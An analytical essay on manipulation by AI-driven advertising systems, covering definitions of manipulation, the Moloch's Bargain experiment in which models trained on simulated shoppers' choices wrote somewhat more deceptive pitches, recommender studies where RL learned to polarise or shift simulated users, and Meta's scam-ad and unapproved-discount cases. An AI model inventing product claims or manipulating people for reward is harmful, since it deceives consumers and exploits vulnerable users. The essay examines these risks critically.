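Here, manipulation means influencing people by deceiving them or exploiting weaknesses in their judgement. Advertising can leave consumers worse off without manipulating them. The woman who paid $43 for a lamp she could have bought for $40 lost money, for example, but nobody tricked her. Scholars disagree about where manipulation begins, and the disagreement matters more when software chooses the ads.

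### Three definitions and one countdown

Suppose an ad for a $60 jacket contains a countdown that reads "Sale ends in 09:59". The countdown restarts for every viewer, and the jacket will still cost $60 tomorrow. A man who had planned to wait a day before deciding buys the jacket with a minute left on the countdown.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum built their theory of online manipulation around hidden influence. They define it broadly as the use of information technology "to covertly influence another person's decision-making", as quoted in *Power and dignity* (Zardiashvili, 2024), a doctoral thesis on online advertising in the EU. They compare the internet to a pair of glasses, which people look through and forget they are wearing. By this definition, a sale ad with a countdown clock is manipulative if the man viewing it doesn't know that the clock restarted for him.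 If the sale really did end in ten minutes, nothing about the clock would be hidden from him, and the definition would not obviously apply, however rushed he felt.

Ryan Calo's *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014) emphasises exploitation. Legal scholars had already argued that sellers take advantage of biases that most people share. In one of Zardiashvili's examples, after a public outcry over diet pills containing ephedra, some manufacturers labelled their pills "ephedra-free" although they had never contained any. The label was true, but it made the pills look safer than their rivals. Calo worries that companies with detailed records of people's behaviour can also find the moments when individual consumers are weak. A countdown shown to everybody is the older kind of exploitation. It becomes Calo's kind if software has learned that a particular man buys under pressure after 11 p.m. and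 shows him the countdown then, even if the countdown is true.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines a system as manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person, intentionally and covertly. The system has such an incentive when the change would increase its reward.

| Ad | Susser and colleagues: hidden influence | Calo: weaknesses found in data | Carroll and colleagues: acts as if to change people covertly |
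|---|---|---|---|
| False countdown, written by a person and shown to everyone | Yes | No, it uses a well-known bias | Does not apply, since no AI system chose it |
| False countdown that software keeps showing because it sells | Yes | Yes, if the software learned whom it works on | Arguably |
| True countdown that software shows people at impulsive moments | Only the timing is hidden | Yes | Arguably, because people cannot see why it appeared |

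Zardiashvili counts an ad as manipulative only if it is hidden and exploits a weakness. The working definition here is wider, since either deception or exploitation is enough. It still leaves out what lawyers call puffery, vague praise that few people take as a factual claim, such as Coca-Cola's slogan "the real thing". The countdown falls within the definition because it makes a specific, false claim about a price.

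### Can software manipulate without meaning to?

People usually think of manipulation as deliberate, but a bandit that counts purchases cannot interpret a countdown clock. If a language model wrote 20 versions of the jacket ad, the advertiser never read them, and the bandit came to favour the one with the countdown, nobody would have intended to deceive anyone.

Carroll and colleagues' definition includes the phrase "as if" to cover such cases, because it makes the test depend on a system's behaviour rather than its intentions. One way to apply it is to imagine that every viewer knew the clock was fake. The countdown would stop selling jackets, and the bandit would stop showing it. The bandit's choice therefore depends on the viewers' false belief, just as a con artist's would. An accurate description of the jacket's lining, by contrast, sells just as well to people who know exactly how the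 software picked it.

The objection still has some merit as a point about blame, because deceiving someone on purpose is worse than failing to check. But the man has the same jacket and $60 less either way, so a definition meant for judging consumer welfare can leave intent out.

If we ignored intent entirely, every misprint would count as manipulation, so it helps to ask why a misleading ad is still running. A wrong price that stays up because nobody noticed it is a mistake, but one that stays up because it brings in buyers has lasted for the same reason as the countdown, even if it began as a mistake.

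Federico Galli, a legal researcher, goes much further in AI-Laws' *Commercial manipulation in the time of AI*. He argues that marketing used to depend on knowing the customer, whereas RL systems are designed to "make them click". They show an ad, measure the response and adjust until the person gives in. In his view, preferences no longer exist before the interaction because the systems engineer them, and manipulation becomes a structural feature of selling online.

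This inference is too quick, because a woman who ignores ten ads and clicks on the eleventh may finally have been shown something she wanted. Galli also describes these systems as approaching certainty about what works, but the reward model behind Meta's AdLlama picked the more successful of two texts only 57% of the time. His argument gives good reason to expect that trial and feedback can find manipulative ads, but it includes no data on how often they do.

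### Training a model on simulated shoppers

The best-known experiment on this question is reported in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025). The title is their term for competitive success that a language model achieves by behaving worse. El and Zou trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, then checked whether the models had become less honest.

For the sales task they used two small open models with 8 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. They trained the models on 1,024 Amazon descriptions of electronic goods and tested them on another 1,024. For each product, a model wrote competing one-paragraph sales pitches. They instructed it to encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description".

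Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the shoppers. It took on 20 personas from a collection of character profiles, each with a short biography. The two that El and Zou print are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Each shopper read two pitches, commented on them and chose which product to buy.

El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. Rejection fine-tuning keeps the pitch that most shoppers preferred, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and throws the other away. Training then makes the winner more likely by reducing

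loss = −log P(winning pitch | product description)

Text feedback, the second method, also trains the model to predict what the shoppers said. It adds a term for each of the 20 comments:

loss = −log P(winning pitch | product description) − Σ log P(comment | product description, both pitches)

A comment may show which part of a pitch worked, whereas a choice alone applies to the whole paragraph. Neither method includes a term for accuracy. Both are simpler than PPO, which Meta used for AdLlama, and each model went through its training data only once.

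A third model, GPT-4o, then read the pitches for the test products and flagged those that seemed unfair or deceptive. One pitch was for a Garmin sports watch case. The untrained model did not mention what the case was made of. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials". After text feedback, it described the case as soft, flexible silicone. The case may well be silicone, but the product description never mentions it, so the model had no basis for the claim.

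### Where the 6.3% and the 14.0% come from

The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. The table shows each gain next to the deception that came with it. El and Zou repeated everything with shoppers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. Those results are in the lower half of the table.

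| Model and training method | Shoppers | Contests won against the untrained model | Pitches flagged before training | Pitches flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Biographies | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | Biographies | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Biographies | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | Biographies | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
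| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Demographics | 58.8% | 2.44% | 2.70% |
| Llama, text feedback | Demographics | 57.1% | 2.44% | 3.58% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Demographics | 54.0% | 1.17% | 1.27% |
| Qwen, text feedback | Demographics | 57.8% | 1.17% | 1.23% |

The 6.3% is the sales margin above an even 50% in the first row, where flagged pitches rose by 5.7% in relative terms. The 14.0% is the relative rise in flagged pitches in the second row, from 2.28% to 2.60%, where the sales margin was 5.9 points. "Increase in sales" also overstates the result, because shoppers had to buy one of the two products. Total sales could not change, and the trained model only took a larger share of them.

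The 14.0% rise is an increase from about 23 flagged pitches in 1,024 to about 27. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, with varying results. It flagged 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of Llama's pitches before training, and 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% after text feedback. The rate changed only in the first check, which accounts for the entire rise.

The untrained models give another estimate of the noise. They had not yet learned from any shoppers, so the shoppers they were about to face should not affect how often their pitches were flagged. But GPT-4o flagged 0.91% of the untrained Qwen's pitches in one half of the study and 1.17% in the other. This 0.26-point gap is nearly as large as the 0.32-point rise that the headline result is based on.

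The strongest sign of a real effect is in the demographic half, where Llama's rate rose with text feedback from 2.44% to 3.58%, or from about 25 pitches to about 37. All three checks after training gave higher rates than any of the three before it. But if each pitch is treated as an independent draw, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in eight. All eight comparisons in the table show an increase, which is harder to attribute to chance, although they share four baselines and are therefore weaker evidence than eight independent results.

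Larger increases in deception did not come with larger gains in sales. The largest relative rise in deception, 57%, came with almost no sales gain, as Qwen won 50.1% of its contests. Qwen's highest win rate, 57.8%, came with hardly any increase in flagged pitches.

GPT-4o was asked whether a pitch recommends, justifies or plays down unfair or deceptive conduct, which is an odd way to check whether the pitch's claims match the product description. In a test on 20 pitches, GPT-4o agreed with human judgement on 18 and wrongly flagged none of the ten honest ones. But ten honest pitches are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, GPT-4o would wrongly flag about ten pitches in each set of 1,024, a large part of all those it flagged.

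### What made the pitches sell?

El and Zou also recruited 40 people online and showed them pairs of pitches for 49 products, one written by the original Llama and the other by Llama after training with text feedback. The 38 who passed the attention checks preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% among simulated shoppers.

The p-value of 0.00016 was calculated as if the 925 answers were independent, but they came from 38 people judging the same few products, so the true uncertainty is larger. The agreement with the simulation is still encouraging for anyone who wants to use simulated shoppers to make ads more appealing.

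It is weaker evidence that deception sells. At a rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would have been flagged as misleading, far too few to explain the preference. In the simulated results, training added flagged pitches for about 0.3% of products. Even if each had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would have added about 0.3 points to a margin of 5.9. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier wording or vague exaggeration that GPT-4o did not flag.

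No buyer in the study received a product, real or simulated, so none could discover that the watch case was hard plastic, return the watch or leave a bad review. The shoppers in the contests also chose from the pitches alone, so models were not penalised for inventing features. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on other knowledge and punish fabrications, which might reduce the problem. In a live campaign, though, that punishment would affect the model's training only if the reward reflected it.

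The effects outside advertising were larger but less consistent. After text feedback, the share of Qwen's social media posts with invented figures rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, and the increase appeared in all three checks. Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Training on approval can make a model less accurate, but the direction of the change depended on the model.

The sales experiment shows that an instruction to stay true to the description did not keep pitches honest, before or after training. El and Zou also noticed a gap in outside safeguards. When they tried to fine-tune an OpenAI model on election speeches, OpenAI's system rejected the job as unsafe, but it allowed them to train the same model to sell.

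### Discounts the shop had not approved

In early November 2026, the marketing adviser Bram Van der Hallen noticed that Meta's software could add discounts that a shop had not requested to its ads. *Meta’s AI ads included unapproved discounts* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the software took offers from the shop's own website and displayed them on Facebook and Instagram, even when the shop had copied an ad with promotions turned off. Van der Hallen traced the behaviour to a separate setting in Commerce Manager, Meta's software for running a shop on its platforms. Advertisers can switch it off there.

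These discounts may have been valid. A shopper who learns of a real 20% offer gains from it, and only the shop has reason to complain. She loses only if the offer has expired or was meant for somebody else, such as newsletter subscribers, and she finds out at the checkout after spending time choosing what to buy.

Part of the feature does learn from response. According to MediaPost's *Meta Automatically Suggests Offers In Ads*, Meta uses earlier advertising activity to detect when viewers are most likely to respond to an offer, and shows it then. So when an ad shows a discount that doesn't apply, there are at least two possible explanations. The software may have misread the website, or it may have learned that ads with discounts get more clicks and so adds them too readily. The viewer and the advertiser see the same ad in both cases. In the case Van der Hallen found, two settings that didn't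 match are enough to explain the error, and nothing points to a learned tactic.

Optimising for response can also make random errors look like a deceptive tactic. Suppose the software that reads advertisers' websites and writes their ads misreads 20 offers in every 1,000, overstating ten discounts and understating ten. If the overstated offers attract twice as many clicks, a bandit algorithm will soon give them most of the impressions. Most of the errors people see will then exaggerate the discount, even though the software errs equally in both directions. To tell whether such a pattern began with the software or with selection, an investigator would need the ads as they were first generated, before anyone had responded, and outsiders don't have these records. If the early errors already lean towards generosity, the generating model has a bias of its own. Otherwise the bias comes from selection.

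A Meta spokesperson told Business Insider that AI can make mistakes and that advertisers are responsible for reviewing what it produces, according to The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools*. The spokesperson was responding to earlier complaints about garbled text and distorted products, not to the discounts. *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026), citing the trade magazine Adweek, reports that since 30 October 2026 Meta's commercial terms have made advertisers "solely responsible" for whatever its AI features create or change, including features that Meta turns on. The earlier wording applied to tools that an advertiser had chosen to use.

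Review by the advertiser, which AdLlama's texts had to pass, is the main safeguard against a language model's invented claims reaching the public. It is less effective when the software changes an ad after approval, because the advertiser may not know what the ad now claims. An agency quoted by Marketing Brew (2026) complained that AI features turned back on when it duplicated approved ads, and then generated new visuals. The clothing brand Snag Tights complained that Meta had spent some of its budget testing AI-generated ads, although it had opted out of every AI feature it could. Several agencies described a similar fault to Business Insider.

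### When can a learner plan to change someone?

A false countdown takes effect immediately, but critics of RL also fear slower manipulation, in which a system changes what people want so that they will be easier to sell to later. A system can learn to do this only if its state includes the person's condition, or some record that reveals it, and its reward includes the person's later behaviour.

An invented example shows why. A shoe shop can show a customer ordinary ads, which bring in an average of $1.00 a week and leave her as she was. Or it can spend a week telling her that everyone else has newer trainers. That brings in only $0.70 in the first week but leaves her anxious about her shoes, and from then on she brings in $1.50 a week. With a weekly discount factor of γ, the two plans are worth

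ordinary ads = 1.00 ÷ (1 − γ)

anxious customer = 0.70 + 1.50 × γ ÷ (1 − γ)

A learner that considers only the immediate reward (γ = 0) leaves the consumer alone, because that earns $1.00 and making her anxious earns $0.70. At γ = 0.9, with future rewards discounted, leaving her alone is worth $10.00 and making her anxious is worth $14.20, so the learner makes her anxious. The choice changes at γ = 0.375. If the learner's data don't show whether she is already anxious, it can't determine when to stop making her anxious and start selling.

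The same planning would protect her if anxiety made her tire of the shop within a month and never come back.

The table applies the test to systems of the main types.

| System | Is the person's condition in the state? | Is her later behaviour in the reward? | Can it plan to change her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidders at Meta and Alibaba | No, only the campaign's | Only within the campaign's total | Not individually |
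| Pinterest's bidder | No | No | No |
| PinDCO, which chooses creatives | Yes, through her past activity | No | No |
| MAPS, which writes personal video scripts | Yes | No, the reward rates the script | No |
| Customer-lifetime-value systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first row needs a qualification because Meta's bidder optimises over several days. It could learn that heavy spending early in the week brings more conversions later, perhaps because people need to see an ad a few times before they buy. It would then have an incentive to influence the audience as a whole, even with no record of whom it had influenced. But it can only raise or lower bids, so it can't choose a more frightening message.

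Customer-lifetime-value systems meet both conditions by design. In *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees*, Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh (2015) trained RL to choose which offer to show people who return to a website. They distinguished CTR (clicks per visit) from lifetime value, which they measured as clicks per visitor. Suppose 100 people make 100 visits and click ten times under one policy, but make 200 visits and click 16 times under another. The first policy has the higher CTR, 10% against 8%, but the second has the higher lifetime value, 0.16 clicks per visitor against 0.10. In their tests on logged data, RL that accounted for future clicks outperformed one-step methods.

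People may come back more often because the offers are good, or because the ads have made them uneasy about their savings. Clicks per visitor would rise in both cases. Meeting the two conditions therefore means only that manipulation over time is possible and that the reward will not discourage it as long as people keep clicking.

### Evidence from simulated users

Two studies have shown RL systems learning to change simulated users. Both concern recommended posts and news rather than ads. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2023), Kasirzadeh and Evans let a Q-learning program recommend political content to users whose opinions shifted with what they saw. The program consistently learned to polarise users early on, because polarised users responded more predictably to content that matched their new views.

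Carroll, Dragan and colleagues examined a more general form of the same incentive in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). A system rewarded for long-term engagement can earn more reward by moving users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. The researchers trained a model to estimate, before a recommender is deployed, how it would shift users' preferences. In their simulations, they penalised recommenders for straying from shifts considered safe. These recommenders avoided manipulative behaviour and still kept users engaged.

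Both simulations assume that content changes what people want, and they also assume the size of the effect. They show that a learner that plans ahead will use this effect if it can, but they don't test whether ads have it. There are reasons to think that a single campaign has little influence on what people want. Most people respond to an ad rarely or never, so the learner gets little information about any individual. Rival advertisers also win many of the auctions for each person's attention, and the rest of the person's feed comes from friends and strangers. A platform that planned across all its ads and posts would have far more control than any one advertiser.

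As of late 2026, there seems to be no public field evidence that an ad system has learned to change people's preferences in order to sell to them later. That is weak reassurance, because the companies that could look for such an effect also run the systems. A good first step would be for researchers to ask members of Facebook's ad-free holdout group what they want to buy, how much they worry about their appearance or possessions, and how much they spend.

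### Selecting a manipulative ad without planning

Most systems in use today fail the test for planning, but they can still end up showing the false countdown. Suppose a bandit has shown the plain jacket ad and the countdown 10,000 times each, and the plain ad has sold 20 jackets while the countdown has sold 30. Thompson sampling will give the countdown 92% of the next impressions. The bandit needs no information about the viewers, no model of how deadlines affect them and no objective that includes future results.

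Whether a bandit algorithm selects dishonest adverts depends as much on the versions it is given as on how it learns. If a copywriter offers two honest versions, the algorithm has nothing dishonest to select. A language model that writes hundreds of versions will eventually produce a false deadline or an invented silicone case. Even if only 2% of versions contain such an error, that is about ten in 500. If false claims draw even slightly more responses, repeated selection can turn a rare error into the version that most people see.

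Consumers do learn to resist. Zardiashvili describes research on "persuasion knowledge", the scepticism that people acquire as they get used to advertisers' tricks. Once enough shoppers have watched a countdown restart, it will sell fewer jackets, and the bandit will show it less often. The bandit will then favour whichever other version sells best, which may use a trick that people have not yet learned to recognise. The software learns from everyone who sees the ad and needs a few thousand impressions to find a new tactic, while each shopper has to learn from her own purchases.

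One-step systems can also change people as a side effect. If bandits at many shops show more discounts because discounts sell, shoppers will see them everywhere and learn to wait for them. Ads without a discount will then do worse, and the bandits will show even fewer of them. This can happen even if each bandit optimises only one impression at a time. Setting the discount factor to zero removes the incentive to make a customer anxious now for the sake of later sales, but it doesn't remove the incentive to use the restarting clock, which produces its reward the same evening.

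## Do ad systems steer harmful ads towards vulnerable people?

A restarting countdown clock can fool almost anyone. Other ads mainly harm a minority of people. For example, a casino ad can harm someone who is trying to stop gambling, and an ad for a fake investment can harm someone desperate for money. In this section, people are vulnerable to an ad if their circumstances make it more likely to harm them. If those circumstances also make them more likely to respond, software that optimizes for responses will tend to show them the ad.

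### Finding gamblers without a category for them

In this example with invented numbers, an online casino asks a platform to find adults who will deposit money, and sets no other limits on the audience. Of the platform's 100,000 users, 5,000 have a gambling problem. They make four deposits per 1,000 impressions, compared with 0.5 for everyone else. The platform has no data on who has a gambling problem, but it can see who watches betting tips after 2 a.m., which 40% of the problem gamblers and 5% of the other users do.

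| Users | Number | With a gambling problem | Deposits per 1,000 impressions | Value of 1,000 impressions at $20 per deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch betting tips after 2 a.m. | 6,750 | 2,000 (30%) | 1.54 | $31 |
| Everyone else | 93,250 | 3,000 (3%) | 0.61 | $12 |

If the best rival ad is worth $20 per 1,000 impressions and the quality scores are equal, the casino wins every auction for the late-night group and loses all the others. Problem gamblers are 5% of users but 30% of the people who see the ad, and they make 77% of the deposits.

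Nobody at the casino or the platform decided to look for addicts. Removing "gambling" from the interests that advertisers can select wouldn't help, because the prediction relies on late-night activity and betting tips. A more accurate model would make matters worse by finding more of the other 3,000.

A charity that helps people stop gambling could reach the same users in the same way. But it would have to outbid the casino, which makes money from each person it reaches.

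Outsiders can't easily check whether real systems behave like this, because platforms reveal little about how they choose an ad's viewers. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok ads and the profiling of minors, explains that auditors have to infer this from the systems' behaviour. They can buy ads and measure who sees them, record what real users see, or set up fake accounts and compare their feeds.

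### Same targeting, different viewers

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads. They compared ads with identical targeting, so differences in who saw them had to come from ad delivery. Ads about bodybuilding reached audiences over 80% male, while ads about cosmetics reached audiences over 90% female. Ads about hip-hop could reach an audience over 85% Black, and ads about country music could reach an audience over 80% white.

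These differences might have arisen because women clicked on the cosmetics ads and the software then showed them to more women. To test this, the researchers made some images more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but software could read the picture. The ads still reached significantly different audiences depending on the hidden image. Viewers could not have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software had probably classified the images and predicted who would respond.

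An advertiser's budget also affected who saw the ad. The same ad reached an audience that was over 55% male with a very low budget and under 45% male with a high one. Ali and colleagues explain that an advertiser with little money tends to lose the auctions for users whom many other advertisers want. Disreputable companies may therefore be able to cheaply reach people whom reputable ones don't compete for.

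The effects extended to job and housing ads. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber job ads, 85% female for supermarket cashier ads, and 75% Black for taxi company ads. Audiences for housing ads ranged from about 51% to 72% Black. Facebook has since introduced a system to bring the actual audiences of some ads closer to the audiences eligible to see them.

The 2019 audit is strong evidence that ad delivery systems can skew who sees an ad without the advertiser's knowledge. But the ads led to real, relevant websites, and most of the ads were about everyday subjects, so the audit didn't test whether harmful ads reach the people they are most likely to harm.

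### Who sees the bad ads on Facebook?

In a later study, *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (Ali, Goetzen and colleagues, 2023), 132 US users installed a browser extension that logged the Facebook ads they saw on a computer for three months. The researchers and two trained students sorted 32,587 of these ads by hand. To judge whether an ad was deceptive, they visited the advertiser's website and looked up reviews.

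The study classes four types of ad as problematic: deceptive ads, clickbait, ads for things that Facebook prohibits, and ads on sensitive subjects such as loans, weight loss and gambling. Participants disliked about half of the ads in each of the first three categories and 44% of the sensitive ones, compared with 29% of ordinary ads. The label "problematic" is broad, since the sensitive ads include ones for savings accounts as well as high-interest loans.

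Problematic ads made up 10% of the ads the median participant saw, but more than three times that share for some people. Deceptive ads were especially concentrated, with 36 people receiving 80% of them. Some of this concentration reflects how much time people spent on Facebook, because ordinary ads were also concentrated, with 60 people receiving 80% of them.

The share of ads that were problematic was 5.1 percentage points higher for participants born before 1980 than for younger participants (95% confidence interval 2 to 8). The baseline share, for younger white men without a degree, was 12%. The share of ads that were clickbait was 1.3 points higher for Black participants. Women's share of problematic ads was 6.4 points lower than men's, mostly because women saw fewer financial ads.

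Advertisers caused some of the age difference, because those running deceptive, clickbait and financial ads included older people in their target audiences more often than ordinary advertisers did.

### What the untargeted 22% can show

For 22% of the problematic ads, advertisers kept Facebook's default audience of all US adults, so their targeting can't explain who saw these ads. When Ali and colleagues looked only at ads with this default audience, older participants still saw a larger share of problematic ads, by 7.7 percentage points (2 to 13), including 4.1 points more clickbait. The share of deceptive ads was 2.8 points higher for Hispanic participants.

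The 22% is a share of ads, so it doesn't mean the algorithm caused 22% of the problem. Facebook's software also chose who saw the other 78%, from among the people the advertiser had made eligible. Even for untargeted ads, delivery depends on more than the software's predictions. If reputable companies bid more for younger people, clickbait will win more auctions for older people, whether or not any model predicts that older people like it. The researchers couldn't see advertisers' budgets, so they couldn't rule this out.

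The study also didn't record clicks, so it doesn't test whether older participants saw more clickbait because they, or people like them, had clicked on it before. That explanation would fit the casino example.

Some of the differences between groups are also uncertain. The analysis of untargeted ads covers 36 relationships between ad types and viewer characteristics, and it doesn't correct for the number of tests. Chance alone would make about two of them statistically significant. The study found six, although several overlap. The age difference is the most convincing because it appears both with and without advertisers' targeting. The result for Hispanic participants is weaker because it comes from only 16 people.

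The paper also concludes that Black participants saw more clickbait only when advertisers targeted them. But the estimated difference was almost as large for untargeted ads (1.1 points) as for targeted ones (1.3 points). The estimate for untargeted ads was not statistically significant because there were fewer of them to analyse, so ad delivery may have contributed here as well.

Age and ethnicity are in any case only rough guides to vulnerability. Most 45-year-olds can recognise a fake investment, and some 25-year-olds can't.

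### Diets, bets and alcohol

A weight-loss ad that bores one person can set back another's recovery from disordered eating. In *The Distressing Ads That Persist*, Gak, Olojo and Salehi (2022) studied people with histories of disordered eating and found that targeted weight-loss ads had harmed them emotionally and physically.

The British charity Beat reports similar concerns in *Recovery in a disordered world*. It surveyed 182 people with experience of eating disorders, and 64% felt that harmful ads had targeted them personally. In comments to Beat, many people said that ads had not caused their illness but thought that ads had hindered recovery or contributed to relapse. One person's disorder got much worse after they bought diet pills from a pop-up ad.

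These accounts are good evidence that the ads can hurt people, but weaker evidence that software targets those people, because somebody recovering from an eating disorder will notice diet ads that others scroll past. A better test would compare the ads shown to otherwise similar people with and without a history of eating disorders.

In the Facebook panel, ads for weight loss, gambling, alcohol and other sensitive non-financial products made up about 2% of the total. No age, gender, ethnic or educational group saw a significantly larger share of them. This doesn't rule out steering, because every group includes problem gamblers and the panel had no records of people's health.

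The panel does show one way steering could happen. As many as a quarter of these ads used "lookalike" audiences, for which an advertiser supplies a list of people and Facebook finds others who resemble them. A casino could upload a list of its highest-spending customers, some of them addicted, and ask for more people like them. Neither the casino nor Facebook would have to know which customers were addicted.

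### Cheap phones on TikTok

In *From Scroll to Sale*, Sabri, Mai and colleagues (2026) used 56 automated TikTok accounts to test how behaviour and income affect the ads people see. The accounts viewed 80,169 videos in March and April 2026, and 30% of them were ads.

Some accounts only scrolled, while others also liked, shared or commented on about one video in ten. Liking and sharing raised the proportion of ads, to as much as 37.6%, but commenting did not. The proportion also rose steadily with the length of time an account had been in use. People who enjoy the app most may therefore see the most ads.

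To vary apparent income, the researchers used 12 phones priced from about $80 to $1,000. The most expensive phone received the smallest share of ads, and the cheapest received the largest discounts. People with less money may therefore spend more of their time on ads but also get better offers. TikTok lets advertisers target people by the price of their phone, so the differences could come from advertisers' choices as well as from how TikTok delivers ads.

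The audit measured the number and content of ads, but not whether they were harmful. Fake accounts let researchers change one thing at a time, but they can only imitate the behaviour of people with debts or addictions.

### Click on one scam, see another

The most direct evidence about harmful ads comes from Meta's internal documents. In November 2025 the news agency Reuters published the first of several investigations based on these documents, which The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces. According to the documents, users who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system chooses ads based on users' interests.

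When someone clicks on an ad for a fake investment, the click shows that they were interested, but not that the investment is fake. The ad system records the same click from someone who is worried about her pension as from someone who is checking whether the offer is genuine. If the fraudster also reports each victim's payment to Meta as a purchase, the system gets examples of the people the scam works on.

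Ad systems may also steer harmful ads towards people who have already lost money. The FTC has received reports from victims of investment fraud who then paid a second scammer to recover their losses. Richards (2026) reports in *Meta steered crypto scam victims toward fake recovery ads* that a class action from November 2026 alleges Meta steered victims of cryptocurrency scams towards ads for fake recovery services. No court has tested the claim, but a system that shows ads to people likely to respond would naturally show recovery ads to scam victims.

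Meta's software can also help write such ads. In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz, one of the Reuters reporters, placed test ads offering a return of 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Meta's Advantage+ tool suggested ten alternative versions. One began, "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?", and promised a steady weekly income. Meta proposed running all ten and moving the budget to whichever did best.

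Horwitz declined and ran only his own version. More than 20,000 people saw it and more than three dozen got in touch, including a man who had been up all night looking for work. The suggested text is a common advertising phrase, and a language model could produce it without any plan to exploit the poor. But it appeals to people who are short of money, and if they responded, the software would have spent more on it.

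Rhode Island is suing Meta, which it accuses of helping to create scam ads (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). Three people who say they lost money to fraudulent cryptocurrency projects make a similar claim in a separate lawsuit (Kitson, 2026, *Meta sued over crypto fraud*).

The delivery system also moved scam ads between countries. Taiwan and Singapore required Meta to verify advertisers' identities, and Meta found in tests that this cut scam ads there by as much as 29%. But when Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same ads more often in the other countries the advertiser had selected. According to a document from March 2025, both the revenue and the harm moved with the ads. One would expect this of software that tries to spend an advertiser's whole budget.

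### What Meta's managers decided

Software identified the people who responded to scams, but managers decided how many scam ads could run. Meta banned an advertiser only when its automated systems calculated at least a 95% probability of fraud.

Suppose the systems rate 1,000 advertisers as 90% likely to be fraudsters, and the ratings are accurate. All 1,000 fall below the 95% threshold for a ban, so they stay, including 900 fraudsters. If the only options were to ban advertisers or leave them alone, this threshold would make sense only when wrongly banning one honest business was as bad as letting 19 fraudsters continue.

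An ad system can also be designed to charge suspected fraudsters more in its auctions, as Meta's did. Meta says tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. The higher prices made up for part of the revenue Meta lost by selling fewer scam ads.

Other rules gave known offenders several chances. According to a 2024 document, Meta blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times. Some large accounts received more than 500 strikes without losing access. When automated systems flagged ads from major Chinese agencies, Meta left the ads running until a person reviewed them, which could take days. Staff noted that the delay gave scammers enough time to reach many people.

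Managers also considered what enforcement would cost. According to a February 2025 document, the team vetting suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of Meta's revenue in the first half of the year, or about $135 million. That limit included revenue lost when honest ads were blocked by mistake. Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%, and it chose to require universal verification only where the law demanded it.

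The documents also include Meta's late-2024 projection that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, and that these brought in about $7 billion a year. In the EU, scam ads on Facebook and Instagram have had billions of impressions, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

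### Meta's reply, and what it leaves open

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told Reuters that the documents gave a selective view of the company's work. He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it counted many legitimate ads, but he declined to give a corrected figure. The estimate also covers illegal gambling and other banned goods, so it overstates the share from scams alone. Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

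He added that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. The documents describe plans to cut the share of revenue from scams and banned goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 6% by the end of 2026.

The number of ads removed doesn't measure how many people saw the ones that remained. A fall in reports is more encouraging, but people can report a scam only if they recognise it. Reports would also fall if the delivery system got better at finding people who believed the ads.

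Counting scam ads can be misleading for a similar reason. Suppose an ad for a fake investment gets a million impressions. A tenth of users are easily deceived, and two in every 10,000 impressions shown to them lead to a loss. For everyone else, one in every 100,000 does. If the ad reaches all users equally, 29 people lose money. If half the impressions go to the easily deceived users, 105 people do. If Meta then removed half of all the impressions, about 53 people would still lose money, nearly twice as many as when the full million were spread evenly.

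The documents say that clicking on scam ads leads to more of them, but they don't say how many more, or whether the people who click are poorer, older or lonelier than average. Meta could measure the effect by randomly selecting some users who click on suspected scams, preventing those clicks from influencing their later ads, and comparing their losses with those of other users who clicked.

### $2.1 billion in reported losses

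Americans reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that began on social media, about eight times as much as in 2020, according to the FTC. Nearly 30% of people who reported losing money to any scam said it started there. Among Meta's platforms, Facebook accounted for $794 million of the losses, WhatsApp for $425 million and Instagram for $234 million, according to Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026).

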